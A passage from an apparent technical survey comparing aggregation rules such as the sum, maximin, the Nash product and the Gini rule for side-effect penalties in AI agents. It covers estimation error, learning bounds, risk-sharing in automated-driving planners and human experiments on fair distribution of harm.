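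The agents also receive each user's exact reward at every step, whereas a delivery robot has to estimate what the residents want. In most tasks, a user who receives little now can receive more later, so an agent that keeps a running total can restore the balance. With some side effects, the agent cannot do this. If the robot breaks something that Cleo cannot replace, keeping track of her loss helps her only if the robot can compensate her in another way.

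There is therefore good evidence that algorithms can train agents on the Gini rule, the Nash product and maximin, and that the resulting policies divide benefits differently from policies trained on a sum. This evidence gives little guidance on which rule a side-effect penalty should use.

### An experiment with considerate agents

The doll experiment has the right structure, since an agent with its own task affects five others, but it uses only one map and doesn't test the Nash or Gini rules. A better test would generate many layouts, as Yang and colleagues did for their assistants, and give the bystanders unequal starting levels, because rules that use losses and rules that use levels will often agree when everyone starts at the same level. Some layouts should include a person like Dina, whom the agent cannot help, since maximin may then protect nobody.

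The researchers would also have to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the penalty's weight. Comparing the rules at a fixed caring coefficient would mix up the two, as happened in the doll experiment. They could instead adjust the coefficient for each rule until every agent gives up the same amount of its own reward, for example by taking 5 percent longer over its deliveries, and then compare what happens to the bystanders. Repeating this at several levels of sacrifice would show whether one rule protects people with less sacrifice than another or only protects different people.

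Some of the harm should occur while the agent is working, so that losses build up and a terminal reward alone is not enough. The experiment could then compare an agent that tracks each person's cumulative losses with one that does not. It should also include an agent trained only on the task and a run in which the agent does nothing, since these show how much harm there was to prevent.

The results should list every bystander's loss and final level, along with the acting agent's own reward. An agent trained on the Gini rule will usually get the best Gini score, and one trained on maximin will usually leave the worst-off bystander at the highest level. The individual figures would show cases like P3, in which one bystander bears a large loss for another's small gain.

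## Errors in the estimates of bystanders' values

The delivery robot has to estimate Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's levels under each plan, and some of its estimates will be wrong. These errors affect each aggregation rule differently, even if the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose four plans would each cause a summed loss of 14 points, and the robot's estimate of each total has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The plan that looks best will usually be one whose loss the robot has underestimated. On average, its estimated loss will be about 8.9 points. If the robot picks from 100 such plans, the average estimated loss of the chosen plan falls to about 1.5, although its true loss is still 14.

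*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that if we choose the option with the highest estimated value, we should expect its true value to be lower than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average gap is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

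The effect weakens when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92 percent of the time. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, in which a simulation error had produced disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05.

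An agent in training compares far more than four plans, so it has many chances to find one that looks harmless only because of an error.

### The average and the lowest estimate

Aggregation rules that pick out the worst-off person add a second selection, among people. Suppose n bystanders all have the same true level, and the robot estimates each level with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ. The errors partly cancel in the average, so the average's error has a standard deviation of σ/√n.

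The lowest estimate behaves differently. It is above a given value only if all n estimates are, so

P(lowest estimate is more than x above the true level) = (1 − Φ(x/σ))ⁿ

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As n grows, this probability shrinks for every x, and the lowest estimate drifts downwards.

| Bystanders | Standard deviation of the average's error | Mean error of the lowest estimate |
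|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58σ | 0.85σ too low |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 1.54σ too low |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 2.51σ too low |

The 0.85 matches the figure in Smith and Winkler's example because the lowest of three errors is, on average, as far below zero as the highest is above it. In a maximin robot, the two selections bias the estimate in opposite directions. If the robot chooses among four equally good plans that each affect ten people, the winning plan's lowest estimate is still about 0.96σ too low, so the outcome will on average be better than the robot estimated.

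The bias depends on how many people are near the bottom, so it doesn't always cancel when the robot compares plans. Suppose one plan leaves ten people at 20 points each, and another leaves one person at 19 and nine at 60. Maximin should pick the first plan. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate averages about 16.9 under the first plan and 19 under the second, so the robot picks the second about four times in five. Noise therefore biases maximin against equal outcomes, because more people are close enough to the bottom to wrongly appear badly off.

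The sum rule has a similar problem when it adds up truncated losses. If a bystander loses nothing, overestimates of the loss still count while underestimates are truncated to zero, so the estimated loss averages about 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. With 100 unaffected bystanders and a standard deviation of 2, the robot expects a harmless plan to cause a total loss of about 80 points, so it prefers a plan that it knows will take 30 points from one person and nothing from anyone else. A robot that minimized the largest loss would choose correctly here, because it would estimate the harmless plan's largest loss at about 5 points.

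### The person the robot knows least

Errors are rarely the same size for everyone. Suppose ten residents all have a true value of 50, and the robot's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for nine of them but 10 for a new tenant it has hardly observed. The new tenant has the lowest estimate about 38 percent of the time, rather than the 10 percent expected if all the errors were the same size. When that happens, the estimate is about 10 points too low on average, and a maximin robot will impose losses on the other nine to correct a disadvantage that doesn't exist.

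The robot can also make the opposite mistake. If the new tenant is really at 40, the estimates will fail to show this about a quarter of the time, and the robot will protect somebody else. Under the sum rule, the new tenant's points count the same as anyone else's, however low the estimate is.

However, maximin can also be the more reliable rule. *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) gives an example with two groups whose utilities are 4 ± 1 and 9 ± 8. The lower of the two utilities is 3 ± 2, while their average is 6.5 ± 4.5. If the robot has an accurate estimate of the worst-off person's utility and everyone else is clearly better off, large errors about the others hardly affect maximin.

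The Nash product magnifies small errors in the estimated values of people near the disagreement point, and these errors do not balance out. If the disagreement point is zero and the robot is equally likely to estimate 2 or 6 for someone whose true value is 4, the average of the logarithms is the same as if that person's value were about 3.5. For Ana, whose true value is 50, errors of the same size have the same effect as lowering her value to only 49.96.

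### Errors that an average hides

A robot can treat one person badly even when its error in the average is small. If it overestimates Cleo's level under one plan by 40 points in a building with 100 residents, and is right about everyone else, the average is off by only 0.4. A designer who checks the average will see almost nothing wrong, though Cleo may lose most of what she has.

Averaging also fails when the errors have a common cause. Suppose the robot learned from people who don't mind noise, so it underestimates how much every resident dislikes a noisy route. If any two residents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average's error is

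σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors in residents' estimated losses each have standard deviation σ and a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the error in the average loss across 100 residents has a standard deviation of about 0.51σ, compared with 0.10σ for independent errors. Adding more residents never brings it below 0.5σ. A shared error that is the same under every plan does not change how the sum or maximin ranks the plans, but underestimating how much residents mind noise makes noisy plans look better than they are. No aggregation rule can correct this, because every resident's estimated loss is wrong in the same direction.

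### Why malfare is easier to learn than welfare

Statistical theory can say how much data a designer needs to keep the random part of these errors small. For malfare, the power mean of losses with an exponent of at least 1, Cousins proves a simple guarantee. Suppose each of g people or groups has losses between 0 and r, and the designer averages m independent observations for each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated malfare differs from the true malfare by no more than

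r·√(ln(2g/δ) / (2m))

With losses between 0 and 50, 100 observations per resident and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 7.7 points for three residents and 10.2 for a hundred. The guarantee holds for every exponent from 1 upwards, including the limit where only the largest loss counts, because the error in the malfare cannot exceed the largest error in any individual estimate. The estimate of the largest loss is still biased, but the bias grows slowly enough with the number of residents that the margin covers it.

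Welfare measures have no such guarantee in general. In an example from Cousins, everyone in one group has a utility of 1, and each member of the other group has a utility of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Nash welfare, here the geometric mean of the two groups' averages, is √p. If p is 1 percent, Nash welfare is 0.1, but about 37 percent of the time, 100 observations of the second group will all be 0, and so will the estimate of Nash welfare. The same observations would give an estimate of 0.5 for the ordinary average of the two groups, close to its true value of 0.505.

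Unequal weights make this much worse. If the second group has a weight of one tenth, Nash welfare is p^0.1, which is still 0.1 when p is one in ten billion. A designer would need billions of observations to tell this case from one where p is zero. Smaller weights can increase the number of observations needed without limit.

*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to other rules. Like malfare, the generalized Gini rule gives a score that is never off by more than the largest individual error. For power means of welfare levels, the error in the score is at most a fixed multiple of the largest individual error, except for exponents from 0 up to but not including 1, where no fixed multiple is enough. For the other exponents, the multiple can be large. With an exponent of −1 and 100 people, a one-point error in the estimated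 welfare of someone near zero can move the score by almost 100 points.

These guarantees cover only random sampling error. If Cleo misunderstands the question the robot asks her, more answers from her will not help. The guarantees also assume that the designer has enough observations of every group, and small groups often have few. In Cousins's experiment on predicting incomes, the classifier did noticeably worse for small groups on new data than on its training data. This gap generally widened as the exponent rose, because a higher exponent gives more influence to small groups with high losses. A model can therefore look fair in training partly because it has fitted chance patterns in a few hundred records.

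### The cost of learning by acting

An agent can also learn by trying policies and seeing what happens. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that doesn't know how its actions change the world and acts for T episodes of H steps each. They measure its regret, meaning the difference between the best possible score under a fairness rule and the score of the policy it used, added up over all the episodes. With n people, S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds are:

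| Rule | Regret is at most | Regret can be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin and generalized Gini | H²·S·√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash product | n·Hⁿ⁺¹·S·√(AT) | n·(H/2)ⁿ·√(SAT) |

All the upper bounds grow with √T, where T is the number of episodes, so quadrupling T halves the bound on average regret per episode. The bounds for maximin and the Gini rule do not depend on the number of people, but regret under the Nash product grows exponentially with that number.

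Much of this seemingly decisive objection to the Nash product comes from the units. Each person can receive up to H points per episode, so the product for n people can be as large as Hⁿ. In a ten-step episode, that is 1,000 for three people and 10 billion for ten. If we divide each upper bound by the highest possible score under its rule, the bound for the Nash product is n times the one for maximin, which is still a disadvantage but a far smaller one.

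Mandal and Gan's algorithm relies on optimism. The agent picks whichever model of the world allows the highest score while still fitting its observations, follows the best policy for that model, and corrects the model when the results fall short. It therefore deliberately exposes itself to the optimizer's curse so that it can learn from the shortfall. This is harmless in a simulator, but it would harm the residents of the apartment building. The bounds also assume a finite set of states and rewards that the agent knows or can observe.

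Cousins, Asadi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn near-optimal policies for a broad class of rules, with a number of exploratory actions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. The class includes maximin and the Gini rule but not the Nash product. Cousins and colleagues also warn against exploring on behalf of one person at a time. In their example, one action gives the first of two people 1 and the second 0, another does the reverse, and a third gives each of them 2/3. An agent that explored first for one person and then for the other would probably learn too little about the third action, which is the best under maximin.

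### One person's influence on the result

The same contrast between rules appears in research on privacy. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) design methods for distributing aid under differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's data not change an algorithm's output by much. They maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, partly because each person's welfare is between 0 and 1 and so can change the sum by at most 1. Under maximin or the Nash product, one person with a welfare of 0 makes the whole score 0, regardless of everyone else's welfare. Jacobsen and Kohli leave private versions of those rules to future work.

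A designer who uses maximin in a side-effect penalty wants some of this sensitivity, because one person's misery is supposed to change the robot's behaviour. But maximin responds in the same way to real misery and to a mistaken estimate of it, so any remedy that makes the rule less sensitive to mistakes may also make it less protective.

### Shrinking estimates and using confidence bounds

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value one would expect without that estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about their paper, describes the approach as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the data on all the options to estimate each one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies a related method to experiments, where the results people select tend to look better than they are.

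The same adjustment works for people. If levels in the population have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the estimate has an error of standard deviation σ, then

adjusted level = k × estimate + (1 − k) × μ, where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose residents' levels have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, and the robot estimates Cleo's level at 10 from a single observation, with an error of 12. Then k is 0.5, and her adjusted level is 25. For a resident whose level is estimated with an error of only 4, k is 0.9, so the adjustment is small.

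To use a lower confidence bound, the designer subtracts a margin from each estimated level, or adds one to each estimated loss, before applying the rule. Cousins's 2022 paper calls this a safe choice because, with high probability, the true score is at least as good as the calculated one. If Cleo's estimated level is 10 with a standard deviation of 12, a margin of two standard deviations lowers it to 10 − 24 = −14.

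Given the robot's information, Cleo's true level is as likely to be 10 as 40. The table shows the figure the robot would use in each case.

| Method | If she is really at 10 | If she is really at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Shrinking | 25 | 25 |
| Lower confidence bound | −14 | −14 |
| Nine more observations, then shrinking | about 13 | about 37 |

If Cleo is badly off, shrinking makes her look much better off than she is. It also reduces her influence under the sum rule, because it halves the estimated differences between plans for her but barely changes those for other people. Residents the robot seldom observes would then count for less, and these may be the people who seldom leave their flats. Shrinking towards the mean of a narrower group, such as residents with limited mobility, reduces this problem if the designer knows who belongs to it.

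The confidence bound makes it unlikely that the robot will overlook Cleo, but it also makes maximin give more weight to whoever the robot knows least about. In the building with the new tenant, a margin of two standard deviations would put typical residents at 46 and the new tenant at 30, so the robot would nearly always treat the new tenant as the worst-off. This seems acceptable when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, since overlooking someone would be the worse mistake. For small delays, shrinking is probably better, because it avoids taking points from known people to protect others from losses they probably won't suffer.

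### Averaging over the few worst-off

A designer can also replace the lowest level with the average of the lowest few. With 100 equally placed people, the average of the ten lowest estimates is still about 1.7σ too low, compared with 2.5σ for the lowest alone. The random variation in the score falls proportionally more, from about 0.43σ to 0.19σ.

The generalized Gini rule is a smoother version of maximin. For three equally placed people, weights of 3, 2 and 1 reduce the bias from 0.85σ under maximin to 0.28σ.

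This stability comes with less protection for the worst-off person. In a group of ten, a plan that takes 9 points from the worst-off person can be chosen if it gives each of the other nine slightly more than 1 point. Among the robot's original plans, averaging the two lowest levels selects P2, which leaves Cleo with 16 points instead of the 20 she has under maximin's choice, P3.

Jacobsen and Kohli describe a related method that gives aid to whole units, such as neighbourhoods, instead of selecting individuals. Averaging measurements within a unit removes much of the uncertainty about individuals, so the method works better when individual welfare is hard to predict. But it can miss a badly off person in a comfortable neighbourhood.

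### Collecting more data on the lowest entry

Only the last row of the table, collecting more data, helps tell whether Cleo is badly off or only appears to be. More data reduce the error itself, so the shrunken estimate and the confidence bound both approach her true level.

Cousins's 2022 paper argues that designers should collect more data on some groups than on others. Under maximin, if two groups have utilities of 1 and 10, nearly all the effort should go into measuring the first group's utility. Once the designer knows the second group's utility to within 9 points, a better estimate cannot improve the result.

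For malfare with exponent p, one more observation of person i narrows the upper bound on the total by roughly

(εᵢ·wᵢ / 2mᵢ) × (lossᵢ / malfare)^(p−1)

where εᵢ is the current margin of error, wᵢ the person's weight and mᵢ the number of observations so far. Further data are therefore most useful for people with wide margins, few observations and large losses. Under the sum, p is 1 and the size of the loss drops out. Cousins notes that the formula is a heuristic, since nobody can know in advance how new data will change an estimate.

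A robot that checks only the lowest estimate can miss a person whose estimate is too high. If it wrongly puts Cleo at 45, for example, her estimate is not the lowest, so the robot never checks it. A more careful version of the formula adds the margin of error to each person's estimated loss before comparing them, so the robot also pays attention to people it knows little about, even if their estimates look normal. The robot could use these confidence bounds to decide whom to ask, and shrunken estimates to decide which plan to follow. However, the residents with the least time or energy may receive the most questions.

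## Combining several rules in one system: risk to road users in automated driving

An automated car has a fraction of a second to estimate the danger to a cyclist from its sensor data before it must choose a path, so it can't ask people more questions when its estimates are poor, as the delivery robot can. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that combines several aggregation rules in one objective function. The planner counts the car's passengers as well as bystanders, so it also divides risk between these two groups.

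### Estimating each road user's risk

The planner generates many candidate paths and calculates a risk for each road user on each path:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability that the person and the car collide, and H is the harm a collision would do, from 0 for none to 1 for the greatest possible. A neural network predicts where other road users will move and how uncertain each prediction is, and p is calculated from these outputs. Because p and H change along the path, the planner uses the highest value of p × H as the path's risk.

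H depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed. If road users A and B have masses m and speeds v and meet at an angle α, then for A

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne truck, each travelling at 10 metres per second, collide head-on, the car's speed changes by about 18 metres per second and the truck's by about 2. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. H is then the probability that the collision causes a serious injury. They deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

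The planner next rules out every path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. If every path exceeds it, the planner chooses among them by risk alone, ignoring speed and comfort.

### The combined cost

For the remaining paths, the planner adds costs for slow or uncomfortable driving to a risk cost:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

With n road users, the four terms are:

- Average risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
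- Equality: J_E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users
- Maximin: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, with each rᵢ at least 0 and below 1

The average-risk term is the sum rule divided by n. The responsibility term reduces the weight of people who create the danger. The planner computes the area each road user can physically and legally reach, and treats a collision outside that area as that person's responsibility. Drivers also get a small rᵢ that depends on their vehicle's mass. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one running for his life, and that the planner has only limited information about such circumstances.

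They say the discount never makes the planner try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but their formula allows it. The average-risk term gives each person's risk a weight of 1/n, and the discount subtracts the full rᵢ from that weight. With three road users and an rᵢ of 0.5 for the cyclist, the cyclist's weight is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so endangering the cyclist lowers the cost. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), divides the discount J_R by n, which makes the weight +1/6.

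### Three road users and four paths

The maximin term is based on the worst possible injury, but the person who could suffer it may be at very little risk. Suppose a car can take either of two equally fast and comfortable paths, A or B.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Greatest harm | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% × 0.2 = 0.002 | 10% × 0.5 = 0.05 | 1% × 0.4 = 0.004 | **0.5** | 0.05 |
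| B | 1% × 0.2 = 0.002 | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.1% × 0.9 = 0.0009 | 0.9 | **0.005** |

The maximin term favours A, because nobody on A could suffer a harm above 0.5. But the cyclist's risk on A is ten times the highest risk on B. The harm of 0.9 on B threatens the pedestrian, who has the lowest risk of the three. Maximin would pick B if it were applied to risks. The planner instead applies it to harms and ignores their probability, which is the fault Harsanyi illustrated with the plane crash. Geisslinger notes that the prediction model assigns a small probability even to some collisions that could not happen.

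The other terms don't necessarily correct this. With equal weights and γ = 1, the maximin term favours A by 0.4, while the average-risk and equality terms together favour B by only about 0.045. Those two terms outweigh the maximin term once γ is above about 29, but a harm of 0.5 then adds only about a billionth to the cost. Geisslinger set γ by experiment so that the maximin term would usually be about as large as the others. Although γ looks like a purely technical constant, it therefore strongly affects how the car treats unlikely injuries.

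Like other penalties on differences between people, the equality term can reward levelling down. Suppose two other paths have the same greatest harm and the following risks, in thousandths. The last column weights average risk at 0.53 and equality at 0.12, values Geisslinger later took from a survey.

| Path | Passenger, cyclist, pedestrian | Average | Average difference | Cost, equal weights | Cost, survey weights |
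|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 6, 6 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 7.33 | **2.79** |
| D | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | **6** | 3.18 |

Path D triples the passenger's risk and helps nobody, yet a planner with equal weights chooses it. In general, raising the lowest risk by a small amount x raises the average by x/n and lowers the average difference by 2x/n. This reduces the cost whenever w_E is more than half of w_B.

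The survey weights pass that test, but the responsibility discount can undo the protection because it multiplies a person's weight in the average by 1 − rᵢ. With the survey weights, raising the lowest risk reduces the weighted total if the person facing that risk has an rᵢ above about 0.55. Dividing J_R by n does not prevent this.

### Harm in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimizes only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. Judging by the 100 highest risks in each group, the combined planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put others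 at much lower risk, especially vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the comparison with the survey weights and adds planners that each use one rule. The table gives the total harm from all simulated collisions. The column for everyone outside the car also includes the vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Car | Everyone outside the car | Vulnerable road users | Total |
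|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | **8.97** | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | **14.90** |
| Equality only | 14.74 | **5.50** | **0.89** | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Even the selfish planner nearly halves total harm, so most of the reduction comes from considering risk at all. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner mainly changes who gets hurt. It more than halves the harm to vulnerable road users but raises the harm to the car by 0.51.

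The case for combining the rules is weaker. Average risk alone did slightly better than the combination for the car and for everyone outside it as a group. The combination did better only for vulnerable road users, by 0.08, and that difference could easily be due to chance because the figures are based on few collisions.

Using maximin alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk, and it harmed vulnerable road users more than the selfish planner did. Using equality alone protected them best, but compared with using average risk alone, it increased the harm to the car by 5.42 and reduced the harm to everyone outside the car by only 0.08. Levelling down would produce this pattern, but the totals, which also include the car's collisions with fixed objects, don't show why it crashed more often.

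The limit on acceptable risk made more difference than the choice between the combined planner and average risk alone. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, and the groups' shares hardly changed. With a limit ten times stricter, total harm was 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that driving slowly or stopping can cause collisions in a simulation where nobody else brakes.

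### Who decides the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to a "social consensus" among road users, and allow that countries or even individuals may choose differently. They justify combining rules partly by citing a European Commission expert group, which recommended shared ethical principles for managing risk.

The dissertation adds examples in which each rule alone makes a choice that many people would reject. The average-risk rule, for instance, selects a 50 percent chance of the greatest harm to one person over a 50 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 to each of two people. A weighted sum of the rules can keep these faults, as it does when it selects path A or D.

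Geisslinger obtained the weights by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary risk distributions in which they had no stake, an idea he takes from Rawls. The average weights of 247 participants were 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. Most participants were men in their twenties, and most were German. Geisslinger acknowledges that averaging conflicting views produces a compromise rather than a consensus.

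The weights also mean something different in the simulation than in the survey. The survey questions used γ = 1 and collision probabilities such as 20 or 80 percent. In the simulation, the average risk to the car was about 3 in 100,000, and γ was chosen to shrink the maximin term. A weight of 0.35 therefore no longer expresses the trade-off that participants made.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) also criticize the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a later summary of the debate, they object that the planner uses some principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict. The maximin term is a clear case of a principle used out of context, because it applies Rawls's principle for social institutions to the severity of a single crash.

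### A driving agent trained on the same terms

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used the average-risk, equality and maximin terms to train a reinforcement learning agent. The agent maximizes a reward for driving well while keeping its expected total risk cost below a limit. Training raises the penalty on that cost whenever the agent exceeds the limit, so the designer sets a limit instead of a caring coefficient.

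Li and Okhrin trained the agent on 1,300 scenarios recorded in US cities and tested it on 75 others. They compared it with a selfish agent and one that had no risk cost.

| Risk cost in training | Limit | Average risk to the car | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Car's risk only | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Three terms | 0.6 | 0.029 | **0.071** |
| Car's risk only | 1.0 | **0.025** | 0.119 |
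| Three terms | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that considering others also makes the car itself safer. That was true with the stricter limit, but with the looser one the car faced less risk when the agent was selfish. The risks to others varied widely, with standard deviations of at least 0.07 in every row.

The training method also mattered. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the agent replays them more often during training. Without this extra replay, at a limit of 0.6, the agent with three terms put others at slightly more risk than its selfish counterpart (0.165 against 0.154).

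The experiment did not include an agent trained on average risk alone, so it cannot isolate the effects of the equality and maximin terms. All three terms had the same weight, so the agent could reduce its penalty by levelling down, which means increasing the risk to safer road users without reducing it for anyone else. The penalty also applies the rules separately at each step, so endangering the same cyclist for a whole minute is penalised no more than endangering different cyclists in turn.

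### Risk from another driver's point of view

These systems estimate everyone's risk from the car's own information. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that this can miss part of the risk to others. Suppose an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The car knows its own plan and may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver cannot predict it.

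Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate two risks for each possible collision. The risk to the car accounts for uncertainty in its predictions of how the other vehicle will move. The risk to the other vehicle accounts for an estimate of how uncertain its driver is about the car. An egoistic planner minimizes the risk to the car, an altruistic planner minimizes the risk to the other vehicle, and a collective planner minimizes the average of the two.

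The comparison of the planners covered 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The altruistic planner had the highest overall risk because it endangered the car so much. In one merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when others could predict the car's movements well and waited for a wider gap when they could not.

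The collective planner minimizes overall risk, so its low overall risk is unsurprising. The more informative result is that the car had to accept little extra risk. But the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models for estimating it are still at an early stage. All three planners also add up risks, so the study tests a change in the entries being added, not in the aggregation rule.

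Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the 2022 planner ignores differences between the two sides of a collision. This is true of differences in uncertainty, but the planner does account for differences in injury. When a car and a truck collide, its harm formula assigns the car's passenger a far larger change in speed than the truck driver.

A high risk from another driver's point of view can mean that the driver is about to steer into a car they have not seen, or that they may only be startled when it appears. The measure used by Tolksdorf and colleagues does not distinguish between these cases, so a designer who adopted it would have to decide whether to count a fright in the same sum as an injury.

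## What people judge to be a fair distribution of harm

Geisslinger took the weights for his planner from a survey, and other designers could do the same. Psychologists and economists have asked people to divide gains, pain, penalties and traffic risks, but few of their experiments involve an AI agent. Most of the experiments offer only two or three options, so they show which of the available rules people prefer but not whether they would prefer a different one.

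### Sums and products in the division of gains

Moore and colleagues compared the sum with the Nash product by asking US adults to pick the "best compromise" in scenarios where three health proposals offered benefits such as shorter waits or extra years of life. Some participants saw a chart whose area represented the sum of the benefits. Others saw a chart whose volume represented the product, both charts, or only text. Each condition had 102 participants.

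When the two rules disagreed, people shown charts chose the product rule's proposal in 67 to 76 percent of their responses and the sum rule's in 11 to 18 percent, even when the chart was designed to represent the sum. For people shown only text, the figures were 54 and 17 percent. But when the rules agreed, the text-only group chose the proposal that was better under both rules in just 42 percent of cases, so many of them may have struggled with the numbers.

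The main scenarios don't show whether people favour the product or simply favour equality, because whenever the rules disagree, the product selects a proposal that gives all three groups the same benefit. Maximin favours that proposal too. In Moore and colleagues' other, more informative comparisons, people still favoured the product when the benefits were random numbers. They also preferred its choice to that of maximin, and to that of a sum with a penalty for inequality, whenever the rules disagreed.

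Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the main scenarios where the sum and the product gave the same answer, it chose that answer more often than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. Smaller models were closer to guessing. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

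Moore and colleagues know of only one earlier comparison of the two rules, a 1993 bargaining experiment by Ken Binmore and others in which it was harder to push participants towards the sum's answer than towards some others. The sum does better against maximin. Moore and colleagues cite work by Justin Bruner in which people maximized the total rather than the level of the least advantaged person.

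### Choosing a principle without knowing one's position

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they did not know their place in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an AI assistant in five studies with a total of 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four whose other three members were really computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant decided whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players who already had good fields.

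Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others did not. Those who did not know had 9.3 times the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged in the first study, and 2.2 to 4.5 times the odds in the next three. Mentions of fairness in people's explanations predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk did, which suggests they were not only insuring themselves against a bad field.

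Participants then received a new position and chose again. In the second study, among those who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66 percent of those who had not known their field repeated that choice when it would now cost them money, compared with 30 percent of those who had known it. Choices to maximize the harvest were less stable, and about 30 percent of either group repeated them when they had a reason to switch.

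The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" but kept the bar charts of the results. Not knowing one's position then had no significant effect. With 235 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that people were responding partly to the words "most disadvantaged", not only to the distribution.

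Participants also had no option between the two extremes. An earlier experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered more choice. As *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes it, 34 groups of five students considered four principles for distributing income:

- maximize the lowest income,
- maximize the average,
- maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum,
- maximize the average with a limit on inequality.

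According to Weidinger and colleagues, the experiment found support for combining a minimum with maximization. For a side-effect penalty, this corresponds to the sum rule with a floor under each bystander's level. Participants in the AI study who preferred to help the worst-off may therefore have partly wanted a floor, but they had no way to express that preference.

### Dividing pain and penalties

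In all these experiments people hand out benefits, whereas a side-effect penalty concerns losses. Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, asked 68 people in South Korea, most in their early twenties, to divide physical pain. The participants endured 20 seconds of a pain test using 4°C water. They then made 150 choices between giving one stranger a longer exposure and giving each of three or four strangers a shorter one, with a total at least as long. They believed the researchers might carry out one of their choices, though nobody actually received the pain.

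On average, participants protected the single person in 59 percent of their choices, and did so more often as that person's exposure grew longer. The model that best fitted the choices compares these two costs:

Harming one person: (1 − α)·C₁ + α·(C₁ + φ)

Harming a group of n: (1 − α)·n·C + α·C

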